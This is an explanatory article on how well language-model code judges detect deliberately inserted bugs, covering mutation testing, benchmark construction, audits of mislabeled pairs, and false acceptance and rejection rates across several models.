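# Do language-model judges catch subtle bugs inserted into working code?

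## What is a code judge, and what is an inserted bug?

A code judge is a language model that reads a program and its specification (a written statement of what the program should do) and decides whether the program is correct. Most judges never run the code. Programmers have long reviewed each other's work in much the same way, but the amount of code awaiting review has grown a great deal since language models began writing it. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) reports that code output per engineer at the company had grown 200% in a year, and that model reviewers now run on nearly every pull request (a proposed change to a shared codebase). At OpenAI, a model reviews all internal pull requests, according to Trębacz's talk *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (2025). A written account of the same title by Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) explains that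 coding systems soon produce more code than people can check thoroughly.

A simple way to test how far such a judge deserves trust is to put a small fault into a working program on purpose and ask the judge about each version. This fault is called an inserted bug. An accidental bug is one that a person or a model made while trying to write correct code. The two kinds may not be equally hard to find.

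### What goes in and what comes out

*From Code to Courtroom* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 42 studies of language models as judges of software and defined such a judge as a function with up to four inputs and three outputs. The inputs are the type of evaluation (one candidate alone, two side by side, or a longer list to rank), the criteria, the item to judge and, optionally, a reference, such as a solution already known to be good. The outputs are a result and, optionally, an explanation and feedback on how to improve the item. A code judge is a narrow case that answers yes or no to whether a program meets its specification. It is usually given one program at a time and no reference.

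The "Full" prompt in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) is fairly typical. It addresses the model as a senior software engineer, supplies a requirement and a Python function, and first asks for a YES or NO verdict. If the answer is NO, the model must explain why, citing particular lines or conditions, and then write a corrected version. Of two shorter prompts, one stops after the verdict and the other after the explanation. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026), which tests judges on hardware designs, asks for a verdict, a confidence level and a short reason. It lets the judge abstain and forbids it to repair anything.

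A verdict can also be a number. *Dockerless* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2026) presents a judge for changes to large codebases. The judge ends by choosing between two symbols, 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect. The model's raw scores for these symbols, $\ell_1$ and $\ell_0$, are combined as $e^{\ell_1}/(e^{\ell_0}+e^{\ell_1})$, which lies between 0 and 1 and serves as an estimate of how likely the change is to be correct.

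### One function and three ways to break it

The following Python function looks up the largest payment in an account. The text between the triple quotation marks is the specification, and the rest is the program.

```python
def largest_payment(user, account):
    """Return the largest payment in the account.
    If the account has no payments, return 0.
    If the user does not own the account, raise PermissionError."""
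    if user != account.owner:
        raise PermissionError
    payments = account.payments
    if len(payments) == 0:
        return 0
    largest = payments[0]
    for i in range(1, len(payments)):
        if payments[i] > largest:
            largest = payments[i]
    return largest
```

Python counts positions from 0, so the loop starts at the second payment and runs to the last. The function is correct. Each row below shows one change to the function, using an example in which Alice owns the account.

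| Inserted bug | Change | An input that exposes it | An input that does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-by-one loop bound | `len(payments)` in the loop becomes `len(payments) - 1` | Alice asks, payments 20, 50, 80: returns 50 instead of 80 | Alice asks, payments 80, 50, 20: returns 80 |
| Mishandled empty input | The two lines that return 0 for an empty account are gone | Alice asks, no payments: crashes instead of returning 0 | Alice asks, payments 80, 50, 20: returns 80 |
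| Missing security check | The two lines that compare the user with the owner are gone | Bob asks about Alice's account: returns 80 instead of refusing | Alice asks, payments 80, 50, 20: returns 80 |

The last column holds the same input three times. Given Alice's payments in that order, the correct program and all three broken ones return the right answer, so a single test with that input would miss every bug. A bug is subtle, roughly, when it changes little of the program's text and the program still works on many inputs, often the ones people try first.

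The off-by-one bug is visible in the code as a stray `- 1`. A good judge would answer NO, point to the loop that stops one payment early, and delete those characters. The other two bugs are missing code. Every remaining line belongs to the correct program, so the only way to notice the fault is to check whether the code implements each sentence of the specification. The missing security check is perhaps the hardest of the three to notice, because the function still works correctly for every authorized user.

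### Tests and oracles

The usual way to check a program is to run it. A unit test is a few lines of code that call one small part of a program with a chosen input and compare the result with the expected one. HumanEval, a widely used collection of short programming tasks, pairs each specification with unit tests and a canonical program, which is a solution that the benchmark supplies and labels correct. *Mutation-based Consistency Testing for Evaluating the Code Understanding Capability of LLMs* (Li and Shin, 2024) reproduces a task that asks for a function to add two numbers. The task's first two tests require `add(0, 1)` and `add(1, 0)` to equal 1. A function that returned the larger of its arguments would also pass both, so a test suite needs more than a couple of tests.

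Every test needs a way to tell whether the result is right. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines a test oracle as a procedure that distinguishes a system's correct behaviour from its incorrect behaviour, and traces the term to a 1978 paper by William Howden. The oracle may be a list of expected values, a formal specification, an earlier version of the program, or a person who looks at the output. Some faults can be detected with almost no oracle. The function that crashes on Alice's empty account is plainly wrong, but detecting the fault in the function that returns 50 requires an oracle that accounts for the 80. Where no automatic oracle exists, the paper notes, people have to check the output themselves, which takes effort.

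The main reason to use a language model as the oracle is that tests are hard to write and run. He and colleagues point out that test suites take human effort to design, and that some programs, such as web scrapers, are awkward to test at all. In a large codebase, the tests won't run until someone has assembled the right versions of all the other software they rely on. Zeng and colleagues describe building a separate environment for every codebase, and add that many private and older codebases have no usable environment or no adequate tests. They therefore used their judge, which searches the codebase but runs none of it, to score a coding model's attempts during training. The resulting model solved 62.0% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues, against 62.4% for a model whose training rewards came from running tests. The judge saw a reference solution alongside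 each attempt, which many judges don't have.

*Inferring Code Correctness from Specification* (Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) considers a judge that is given only a specification and a program, with no tests, examples or reference. It shows how such a judge can fail, using a program that should decide who wins a coin game. Under the rules, Alice moves first and should win with the input 2 and 1, but the program outputs "Bob". A model that read the specification and the code together worked through this case, but it followed the code's behavior instead of the specification, gave "Bob" as the correct output, and accepted the program.

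### Where inserted bugs come from

Inserting bugs is much older than language models, and it began as a way to check how well test suites find bugs. A tool makes many copies of a program, each with one small mechanical change, and runs the test suite on every copy. The altered copies are called mutants, and the rules that produce them are called mutation operators. An operator might replace plus with minus, "and" with "or", or "less than" with "less than or equal", shift a constant by one, or delete a statement. A mutant is caught if it makes any test fail. If every test still passes, the suite probably has a gap, unless the mutant behaves exactly like the original and so contains no bug. Changing `>` to `>=` in `largest_payment` produces such an equivalent mutant. Ordinary operators could produce all three broken versions of that function.

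The idea goes back to DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward (1978), in *Hints on Test Data Selection*, who observed that tests which uncover simple errors often uncover much more complex ones too. They called this the coupling effect. Two years later, now with Timothy Budd, they set out the reasoning formally in *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation* (1980). Let $f$ be the function that the programmer was meant to implement, $P$ the program, and $P^*$ the function that $P$ actually computes. The competent programmer hypothesis holds that a competent programmer who understands the task writes a program that is at least nearly right: either $P^* = f$, or some program $Q$ "close" to $P$ has $Q^* = f$. A set of test inputs $D$ is then good enough if it meets two conditions:

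1. $P(x) = f(x)$ for every $x$ in $D$.
2. Every program $Q$ close to $P$ either computes the same function as $P$, or gives a different result from $P$ on at least one $x$ in $D$.

Together with the hypothesis, these conditions prove $P$ correct. If $P$ were wrong, some close program $Q$ would be correct and would agree with $f$ on all of $D$. But $P$ also agrees with $f$ on all of $D$, so $P$ and $Q$ would agree on $D$ and, by the second condition, compute the same function. Then $P$ would be correct too, which contradicts the assumption that it was wrong.

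There are far too many close programs to try, so in practice a tool tries only the mutants, which are the very close ones, and relies on the coupling effect for the rest. Budd and colleagues proved that this is safe for decision tables, a very restricted kind of program, under assumptions such as no two rules leading to the same set of actions. They used experiments instead of a proof for FORTRAN, a language in real use.

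Li and Shin used the method to evaluate language models instead of test suites. If a description matches a program, it won't match a mutant of that program unless the mutant is equivalent to the original, so the right answer is known in advance. They mutated HumanEval solutions in six programming languages and asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 whether the description and code matched completely. Other tests use bugs written by people or language models instead of bugs generated by mechanical rules. All these tests rely partly on the competent programmer hypothesis. A correct program with one symbol changed is still nearly correct, so it resembles the buggy programs a judge will see in practice only to the extent that those are nearly correct too. But a model that misunderstood the specification can write a program that is not close to any correct one.

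### Two ways to be wrong

A judge can make two mistakes. It can call a buggy program correct, which is a false acceptance, or call a correct program buggy, which is a false rejection. The essay *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* describes the same pair of errors in test oracles, as the miss and the false alarm. With a letter for the number of programs in each cell, the possibilities are these:

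| | Verdict: correct | Verdict: buggy |
|---|---|---|
| **Program is correct** | rightly accepted ($a$) | false rejection ($b$) |
| **Program is buggy** | false acceptance ($c$) | bug detected ($d$) |

$$\text{false acceptance rate} = \frac{c}{c+d} \qquad \text{false rejection rate} = \frac{b}{a+b}$$

The detection rate, $d/(c+d)$, is 1 minus the false acceptance rate. (The more familiar terms "false positive" and "false negative" are a trap in this literature. Mahmud treats "buggy" as the positive answer, so a missed bug is a false negative. Jin and Chen treat "correct" as the positive answer, and for them the same missed bug is a false positive.)

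The two rates have different denominators, so either can change without the other. A program that always prints "buggy" has a detection rate of 100%. Mahmud's benchmark shows how close a real model can come to this. It has 114 pairs of designs, one correct and one buggy for the same specification, and the judge sees one design at a time. Most of the bugs are accidental, but the rates are calculated the same way for inserted bugs. The first row of the table is an imaginary judge, and the other two are models that Mahmud tested.

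| Judge | Buggy designs rejected | Correct designs rejected | Detection rate | False rejection rate | All verdicts right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects everything | 114 of 114 | 114 of 114 | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 112 of 114 | 67 of 114 | 98.2% | 58.8% | 69.7% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 110 of 114 | 2 of 114 | 96.5% | 1.8% | 97.4% |

Ranking the judges by detection rate alone would put the useless judge first and the best one last. A judge that ignores the code and rejects a random share $p$ of its inputs has, on average, a detection rate and a false rejection rate that both equal $p$. A detection rate is therefore informative only to the extent that it differs from the false rejection rate. The difference is about 39 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and about 95 for Claude Haiku 5.5.

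Li and Shin guarded against the problem differently, by first asking the model about the original program and showing it the mutants only if it accepted the original. A judge that rejects everything would then get no score at all. However, this also excludes every correct program the model wrongly rejects, so the final score doesn't reflect how many there were.

Matched pairs also make false rejections look less serious than they are, because half of the programs in such a set are buggy. Suppose a company reviews 1,000 changes, 50 of which contain a bug, and the rates in the table hold. GPT-4.1 would catch 49 of the bugs but also reject about 559 sound changes, so only about one in twelve of its rejections would be correct. Claude Haiku 5.5 would catch 48 and reject about 17 sound changes, so roughly three in four of its rejections would be correct.

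## How are the benchmarks built, and can their labels be trusted?

To measure both kinds of error, a benchmark needs a correct program and a buggy one for each specification. The correct program usually comes from a collection such as HumanEval. The buggy one can come from a mechanical rule, a language model or a person.

### Making the buggy program

The easiest way to produce bugs is with mechanical rules. *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023) uses HumanEval solutions with an operator flipped to its opposite, so that division becomes multiplication or `>=` becomes `<`. A tool can do this thousands of times and record exactly which symbol it changed, but the bugs are all rather alike. Mahmud also tested judges on 50 mechanically generated hardware mutants, 45 of which swap an operator or logical connective, exchange the two branches of a conditional,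 or reverse an equality test.

A language model can write more varied bugs, but its work needs checking. *DebugBench* (2024) used GPT-4 to put 2,760 bugs into working programs, on a budget of about $124, or 4.5 cents a bug. People then inspected the results. Each bug had to make the program fail a test, match its assigned type, resemble a real mistake and carry no obvious clue, such as a comment pointing it out. GPT-4 sometimes wrote a different type of bug from the one requested, or one that was unlikely to occur in practice.

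Some clues got through anyway. *Diff-Based Code Corruption Using LLMs for Large-Scale Bugfix Benchmarking* (Szalontai, Verebics and colleagues, 2026) reports a comment reading "Here is the bug" and a variable with the value "bug introduction". It also reports that Python cannot parse 832 of the 1,414 buggy Python programs. Some of these failures are intentional, since the bug types include missing colons, but a program that won't parse is a poor test of whether a judge can find subtle bugs.

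Szalontai and colleagues built their own collection, MegaBugFix, to avoid these problems. They started with real mistakes from Project CodeNet, an archive of almost 14 million answers to programming problems that records which answers passed. They paired wrong answers with similar accepted ones from the same user, which left 10,310 pairs after filtering. They then trained an open model, WizardCoder-13B, on these pairs to read the correct program and write a diff, a list of the lines to delete and insert to get the buggy version. The diff format mattered because models that had to write out the whole buggy program often returned the original unchanged.

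The trained model then wrote ten diffs for each of 3,438 correct programs. The researchers discarded duplicates and any programs that didn't parse, passed all their tests, were identical to the original, or differed too much from it. That left 12,629 buggy programs, a little over a third of the total. The median change affects three lines. To see whether the bugs were realistic, the researchers trained four small models on them, and all four got better at fixing bugs in other benchmarks. This is only modest evidence of realism, because the models had at most 1.5 billion parameters and may have improved simply from practice at fixing code.

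People can also write the bugs. To build HumanEvalPack, Muennighoff, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *OctoPack*, inserted a bug by hand into each of the 164 HumanEval solutions in six programming languages, for 984 bugs in total. Each buggy program still runs but fails at least one unit test. The first task asks whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given threshold. The correct program computes the absolute difference, `abs(elem - elem2)`, for every pair, and the buggy program omits `abs`. For the list 1, 2, 3 and a threshold of 0.5, the buggy program returns True instead of False because 1 − 2 is −1, which is less than 0.5. This small edit causes errors on many inputs. The program returns True for any list with two different numbers and a positive threshold, because subtracting the larger number from the smaller always gives a negative result.

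Jin and Chen built their dataset from the HumanEvalPack bugs, QuixBugs and MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems). QuixBugs is a set of 40 short algorithms with one faulty line each. MBPP has simple Python tasks with correct solutions but no buggy ones, so Jin and Chen took buggy versions from an existing corpus. Some of these contained only the opening part of a program, and Jin and Chen completed them with the rest of the correct solution. They also sorted all the bugs into six categories, including missing logic, excess logic and operator misuse.

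### The check behind each label

The two programs in a matched pair share a specification, so if a judge tends to accept one and reject the other, the difference must come from the code and not from the difficulty of the task. The labels normally come from a test suite. Let $T$ be the test inputs, $y_t$ the expected output for input $t$, $P$ the supposedly correct program and $P'$ the supposedly buggy one. A careful benchmark keeps the pair only if

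$$P(t) = y_t \text{ for every } t \in T \qquad \text{and} \qquad P'(t) \neq y_t \text{ for at least one } t \in T.$$

The second condition is much stronger evidence than the first. One failed test proves that $P'$ is buggy, provided the expected output is right, but $P$ could pass every test and still fail on an untested input.

Mahmud applied this check to hardware by simulating both designs in every pair, which removed 11 supposedly correct designs that failed their own tests. Mahmud also discarded pairs in which the specification or a comment gave away the answer, and kept only one pair per design. These steps reduced the 363 candidate pairs to 120.

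The check discards any inserted bug that the tests miss, but a judge would be most useful for catching those bugs.

### Changes that change nothing

It also discards equivalent mutants, the altered programs that contain no bug. The same mutation operator, which shifts a constant by one, can produce either an equivalent mutant or a real bug. In the `largest_payment` function, the loop starts at position 1 because the program has already stored the payment at position 0. Changing the 1 to a 0 makes the function compare the first payment with itself, which doesn't affect the result. Changing it to a 2 makes the function skip the second payment, so for payments of 20, 80 and 50 it returns 50 instead of 80. If a benchmark labeled the first version buggy, it would count a false acceptance against every judge that correctly accepted it.

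*Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* (Shu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that between 4% and 39% of mutants are equivalent. No algorithm can determine for every pair of programs whether the two behave the same. Compiling both programs and checking whether the machine code is identical settles some cases. Li and Shin recommend choosing mutation operators that rarely produce equivalent mutants.

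Shu and colleagues tested whether language models could do better, using 3,302 pairs of original and mutant in Java and 1,088 in C. They used half of the pairs for training and half for testing. They gave some models only a prompt that showed both programs and asked whether they were equivalent. They first trained others on the labeled pairs. The score is the average F1 over the two classes, equivalent and not equivalent. F1 combines precision (the share of pairs put in a class that belong there) with recall (the share of pairs in the class that the model found). The last two rows of the table can be calculated from the number of test pairs in each class.

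| Method | F1, Java | F1, C |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, prompt only | 53.6% | 19.4% |
| GPT-4, prompt with three examples | 55.9% | 24.4% |
| Best prompted model in each language | 60.5% | 59.5% |
| Best trained model in each language | 86.6% | 91.6% |
| Always answering "equivalent" | 13.1% | 45.4% |
| Always answering "not equivalent" | 45.9% | 14.3% |

In C, GPT-4 scored close to what a program would score by always answering "not equivalent". Its recall, averaged over the two classes, was 51.4% in C and 53.8% in Java, where always giving the same answer would score 50%. In C, at least, GPT-4 seems to have treated almost any textual difference as a difference in behavior. Newer models may well do better, since this GPT-4 dates from June 2023. The trained models did far better, but Shu and colleagues drew the training and test pairs from the same 19 Java and 18 C programs, so performance on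 unfamiliar code could be lower.

### An audit of the Jin and Chen pairs

Jin and Chen released 737 pairs with tests: 164 from HumanEval, 533 from MBPP and 40 from QuixBugs. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, Farrag (2026) ran all the programs and found several problems.

The first was that the MBPP tests never ran. Each one had the following form, shown here for a function that adds two numbers:

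```python
def check(candidate):
    assert candidate(0, 1) == 1
    assert candidate(1, 0) == 1
    assert candidate(2, 3) == 5
```

This code defines a check, which runs only when another line, such as `check(add)`, calls it. The released tests had no such line, so any program that Python could load passed, including all 533 canonical programs and 252 of the buggy ones. When Farrag called the checks, 507 canonical programs passed and no buggy ones did.

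The HumanEval and QuixBugs tests did run, but they were too weak to catch every bug. Twelve of the 164 buggy HumanEval programs passed, as did 35 of the 40 buggy QuixBugs programs. Most of the programs that passed are in fact buggy. Farrag reran everything on the strongest public tests, which for HumanEval add many generated inputs. All 40 buggy QuixBugs programs then failed, and only five buggy HumanEval programs still passed.

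MBPP had two further problems. Its 533 pairs cover only 91 different requirements, so each canonical program appears about six times. And of the 528 distinct buggy programs, 277 don't compile, mostly because of faulty indentation, which Python uses to mark where a loop or function ends. Joining the start of one program to the end of another could easily cause this, though Farrag doesn't trace the cause. Jin and Chen told the judge in their prompt to ignore indentation errors. Forty of the programs differ from the canonical version only in indentation, and for 28 of those, the canonical program has no known fault. A judge that follows the prompt should accept these 28, which the benchmark then records as false acceptances.

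Farrag removed duplicate programs and kept only those that ran and whose labels agreed with the stronger tests. Farrag also added Java translations of the HumanEval tasks, which all passed the audit.

| Collection | Distinct canonical programs | Kept | Distinct buggy programs | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 164 | 143 | 164 | 157 |
| MBPP | 91 | 79 | 528 | 251 |
| QuixBugs | 40 | 38 | 40 | 40 |
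| HumanEval in Java | 164 | 164 | 164 | 164 |
| Total | 459 | 424 | 896 | 612 |

Farrag rejected 29 of the canonical programs because they failed a stronger test or a known counterexample, and then compared each with its written requirement. Eighteen of the programs were defective. In eight cases the requirement did not fully specify the input or the answer, and in three the test's expected output was wrong.

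### "Correct" programs that were wrong

Of the 424 canonical programs that survived the audit, 79, or nearly one in five, turned out to be defective. Farrag ran the programs on extra test inputs generated for a separate experiment on proposed fixes, and 36 failed on valid inputs. Farrag then went through all 135 canonical programs that at least one judge had rejected when asked for a verdict, an explanation and a fix, and found another 39 defective programs. Later checks found four more.

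For 29 of those 39 programs, a judge rejected the program and named the actual defect, but the benchmark counted the rejection as a mistake. Many of the defects are obscure, though. Java translations account for 28 of the 39 programs, and they often have faults that the Python originals don't. For example, a Java integer has a maximum size, and a calculation that exceeds it can wrap round to a negative number without raising an error. In 22 of the 39, the only defect appears at a numeric limit of this kind. Whether such a program counts as buggy depends on how literally one reads a specification that doesn't mention large numbers.

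One MBPP program is wrong on small numbers too. The task is to find the smallest natural number whose factorial is divisible by the input. (The factorial of 4, written 4!, is 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24.) For an input of 7, the canonical program returns 6. The correct answer is 7, because 7 is prime and so does not divide 6! or any smaller factorial.

The tests missed this because the example supplied with the task contains the same mistake. It gives 4 as the answer for an input of 5, but 4! is 24, which is not divisible by 5. The right answer is 5, since 5! is 120. Both wrong answers are one too small, which suggests a search that stops one step early, much like the off-by-one bug in `largest_payment`. A program that followed the written requirement would fail the example, and a judge that worked through the arithmetic and rejected the canonical program would be scored as making a false rejection.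 The canonical program passed Farrag's first audit, and for 60 of the 91 MBPP tasks the strongest usable test was only three assertions of this kind.

### Bugs that existed only in the simulator

Mahmud found the opposite error in hardware, where six of the 120 "buggy" designs had no real fault. Three of them use the same logic as the correct design but add an explicit delay, an instruction that makes the simulator wait before updating a signal. The delay was long enough for the output to lag behind the test's clock, so the test compared values at the wrong moment. The other three differ from the correct design only at the start of the simulation. One of these disagreed with the expected output in 2 of 100 comparisons, and all 12 judges called it correct.

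Twelve judges accepted these six designs in 59 of 72 verdicts, which made up half of the 118 apparent misses in the whole benchmark. Without the six designs, the average false acceptance rate falls from 8.2% to 4.3%. The error also made most judges appear to miss 30% to 50% of the bugs from a model with extra training. All of those misses came from the three designs with delays, and nine of the twelve judges caught all of the model's other bugs.

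### What wrong labels do to the two error rates

The effect of wrong labels can be worked out. Let $\alpha$ be a judge's true false acceptance rate and $\beta$ its true false rejection rate. Suppose a share $u$ of the programs labeled buggy are actually correct, and a share $v$ of those labeled correct are actually buggy. If the judge treats mislabeled programs like any others, the benchmark will report

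$$\text{false acceptance} = (1-u)\,\alpha + u\,(1-\beta)$$

$$\text{false rejection} = (1-v)\,\beta + v\,(1-\alpha)$$

Wrong labels make good judges look worse, but they don't change the reported error rates of a useless judge that rejects everything. A perfect judge has $\alpha = \beta = 0$, so its reported error rates are $u$ and $v$, which come entirely from wrong labels. A judge that rejects everything has $\alpha = 0$ and $\beta = 1$, and its reported rates are still 0% and 100%.

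Wrong labels can greatly inflate the reported false rejection rate. Farrag's audit found defects in 79 of 424 programs labeled correct, so a perfect judge would have had a reported rate of 18.6%. That is slightly worse than the 16.0% that Farrag's six judges averaged with the longest prompt. With corrected labels, their average was 5.9%, or 8.7% if programs that fail only at a numeric limit still count as correct. These corrected figures may be a little low because Farrag looked for defects mainly in programs that judges had rejected. Some defective programs that every judge accepted are probably still labeled correct, which lowers the measured rate.

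Counting a canonical program six times always makes the false rejection rate look more certain than it is. If a judge gives every copy the same verdict, a margin of error based on 533 programs instead of the 91 distinct ones should be about 2.4 times as wide. The repetition changes the rate itself only if judges find the repeated programs easier or harder than the rest.

False acceptance rates depend on the "buggy" label, which is more reliable than the "correct" label because a failed test usually reveals a bug. But judges miss so few bugs in these benchmarks that a few wrong labels can account for much of the rate. Of the 528 distinct MBPP programs labelled buggy, 28 have only an indentation fault. A perfect judge would accept those 28, giving it a false acceptance rate of about 5%. Farrag found that the six judges, using the longest prompt, had a false acceptance rate of 5.6% on the programs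 as released and 0.8% on the audited programs.

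## How many inserted bugs do judges catch?

Current judges catch nearly all inserted bugs in short functions. Six models that Farrag tested in November 2026 accepted about 1% of the buggy programs. In a test published in early 2024, GPT-4 accepted about 15% and GPT-3.5 about two thirds. Results are less consistent for longer programs and for bugs that break a rule the specification leaves out.

### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

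In the 2024 test, Li and Shin mutated HumanEval solutions in six languages. They used four types of mutation: replacing an arithmetic operator, replacing a relational operator such as `<`, changing a literal value (10 to 9, for example) and deleting a statement. This produced 38,018 mutants, from which they drew 100 at random for each combination of mutation type and language, or 2,400 in all. The models had to reply with a single digit, 1 if the code matched its description completely and 2 if it didn't, so they couldn't work through the code in writing first. The table gives the share of mutants that each model rejected.

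| Change to the program | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic operator replaced | 38.7% | 90.3% |
| Literal value changed | 20.7% | 84.0% |
| Relational operator replaced | 25.7% | 81.5% |
| Statement deleted | 51.3% | 85.2% |

GPT-4 did worst on bugs made by changing relational operators, but some of those misses may not be mistakes. Li and Shin's example changes `a < b` to `a >= b`, which negates the comparison and would break most programs. A milder change can produce an equivalent mutant, which behaves the same as the original program, and a judge is right to accept it.

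GPT-3.5's average detection rate rose from 33% to 85% when the prompt included one worked example. The example was a buggy program, followed by the corrected code and the answer 2. It may have shown the model how strict to be, or only made it more likely to answer 2. A false rejection rate for each prompt would help settle the question, but Li and Shin don't report one.

Scoring only the mutants whose originals the judge had accepted can exclude a lot of data. In *LLM-as-a-Judge for Contest-Style Human-AI Co-Creation* (2026), four judges each scored 555 mutants of programs from a coding contest, and the main analysis followed a similar rule. The judge had given the original program a passing score in only 1,507 of the 2,220 cases, so the analysis excluded about a third of the cases.

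### Two generations of judges on the same programs

Jin and Chen showed every judge both halves of each matched pair, so their results include both kinds of error. They tested three commercial models, GPT-4o, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and two smaller open ones, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Small 3.1 24B. Each model judged the programs under three prompts, which asked for a verdict alone, a verdict and an explanation, or a verdict, an explanation and a fix. The table below shows the results for the verdict-only prompt, with the average of the three benchmarks in the last column.

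| Judge | Buggy HumanEval programs accepted | Buggy MBPP programs accepted | Buggy QuixBugs programs accepted | Correct programs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.4% | 3.7% | 10.9% | 32.4% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 2.4% | 6.6% | 5.0% | 41.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.5% | 10.3% | 22.5% | 28.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.1% | 3.6% | 27.5% | 61.5% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 6.7% | 5.3% | 40.0% | 45.6% |

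Mistral had the highest miss rate in the table, 40% on QuixBugs, though that is 16 misses among only 40 buggy programs. Claude missed two of the same 40. Llama missed only 3.6% of the buggy MBPP programs, but it also rejected 74.7% of the correct ones.

Judges usually missed fewer bugs when the prompt asked for more than a verdict. GPT-4o accepted no buggy programs from HumanEval or MBPP when it also had to explain its verdict. Claude accepted one of the 164 buggy HumanEval programs when it had to supply a fix as well. But Mistral's false acceptance rate on HumanEval rose from 6.7% to 14.6% when it had to explain its verdict, and Llama accepted 30% of the buggy QuixBugs programs under the longest prompt, compared with 5% when it only had to explain its verdict.

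In November 2026 Farrag gave the same programs and prompts to six newer models from six vendors: GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Qwen 3.8 Flash, MiMo V2.6 Flash and GLM 5.3 Flash. At least two, the Claude and Qwen models, have stronger versions in the same family. For almost all the answers, the models had no tools and had to judge the code by reading it.

The next table compares the two sets of judges. The last column is the detection rate minus the false rejection rate.

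| Judges and labels | Prompt | Buggy programs accepted | Correct programs rejected | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five older models, released labels | Verdict only | 11.5% | 41.9% | 46.6 |
| | Verdict, explanation, fix | 7.9% | 60.7% | 31.4 |
| Six newer models, released labels | Verdict only | 6.8% | 14.9% | 78.3 |
| | Verdict, explanation, fix | 5.6% | 20.3% | 74.1 |
| Six newer models, corrected labels | Verdict only | 1.0% | 3.7% | 95.3 |
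| | Verdict, explanation, fix | 0.8% | 5.9% | 93.3 |

With the longest prompt, the older models caught a few more bugs but rejected far more sound code, and overall they got worse at telling buggy code from sound code. The longest prompt made little difference to how many bugs the newer models caught, since the gap between 1.0% and 0.8% is small enough to be chance.

The newer models are clearly better judges, since the first four rows use the same programs and scoring. How much of that comes from the models themselves is less certain, because the sampling settings and system prompt changed too. Most of the remaining misses disappear with the labels corrected. (The corrected set also includes Java programs, which the other rows don't.)

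Under the longest prompt, six judges each reviewed 612 buggy programs and wrongly accepted one in only about 29 of the 3,672 reviews. Farrag also tested a coding agent based on GPT-6.2 Astra that was allowed to run code. It accepted none of the 157 buggy HumanEval programs but rejected 26 of the 143 correct ones.

All three collections have been public for years, so the models have probably seen the correct solutions in training. A judge that has memorized the original could spot a changed symbol without working out what the change does. The corrected figures may therefore be somewhat higher than the judges would score on unpublished short functions.

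### Did the judges find the bug that was there?

A judge can reject a buggy program for a fault the program doesn't have. The verdict still counts as a detection, even though the judge missed the bug. This must have happened fairly often with the older models, since a judge that rejects 60% of sound programs over imaginary faults will presumably reject many buggy ones for the same reason.

Jin and Chen had GPT-4o compare each explanation with two labels for the inserted bug, its category and its symptom. Among correct rejections, the explanation matched the symptom in 91% to 100%, depending on the model and benchmark, but matched the category in only 38% to 75%. They conclude that judges are good at detecting that a program goes wrong but much less reliable at diagnosing why.

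Both measures have problems. The symptom labels are broad ("incorrect output" is one), so an explanation that merely predicts a wrong answer will often match. The category labels can be too strict. In one of the paper's examples, the program should count the digits of a number by removing them until the number reaches 0, but the loop stops when the number reaches 12. The judge pointed to the faulty condition and explained that the loop should continue to 0, which would have told a programmer exactly what to change. But it described the bug as missing logic, and the benchmark's category was a misused value, so the explanation counted as a mismatch.

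Farrag also checked whether the judge's explanation identified the inserted change. A second model received the specification, both versions of the program, the lines on which they differ, and the judge's explanation with its proposed code removed. It classified the explanation as identifying the change in 99.5% of the 3,643 correct rejections. In four reviews, the explanation cited a different defect.

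A model that marks other models' explanations might accept wrong ones, so Farrag tested the markers with controls. The easier controls mixed genuine explanations with explanations taken from other tasks, and the markers sorted all 60 correctly. The harder controls included explanations rewritten to blame an unchanged line in the same program. The markers rejected all 30 of those and accepted all 30 genuine explanations shown alongside them. No person has checked the marking, but the results on the harder controls indicate that the markers at least take into account which line an explanation blames.

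In one example of good detection, Claude Haiku reviewed a QuixBugs function meant to compute the greatest common divisor of two numbers by repeatedly replacing them with a smaller pair. The model traced the call `gcd(35, 21)` to `gcd(14, 21)` and noticed that the next call would have the same arguments, so the function would never finish. Its fix moved the remainder into the second position, and the corrected function returned 7, the correct answer.

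The fixes are a further test of understanding, because a judge that has misdiagnosed a bug is unlikely to repair it. Of the 3,643 correct rejections, 3,391 came with a fix that passed the task's tests, or 93.1%. How impressive that is depends on the tests:

| Tests used | Fixes that passed |
|---|---|
| Java versions of the HumanEval tests | 98.5% |
| MBPP, released assertions only | 98.0% |
| HumanEval, extended suite | 91.5% |
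| QuixBugs | 90.7% |
| MBPP, extended suite | 68.0% |

Across the two extended suites, 85.1% of the fixes passed. The two MBPP rows cover different tasks, so the tests may not explain all of the 30-point gap between them. Still, three assertions are easy to satisfy, and quite a few fixes probably removed the inserted bug but failed on an unusual input or a case the specification doesn't settle.

### Which bugs are hardest to catch

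The newest judges missed only about 29 bugs between them on these benchmarks, too few to show which kinds of bug are hard. Weaker judges make more mistakes, so their results are more useful for this.

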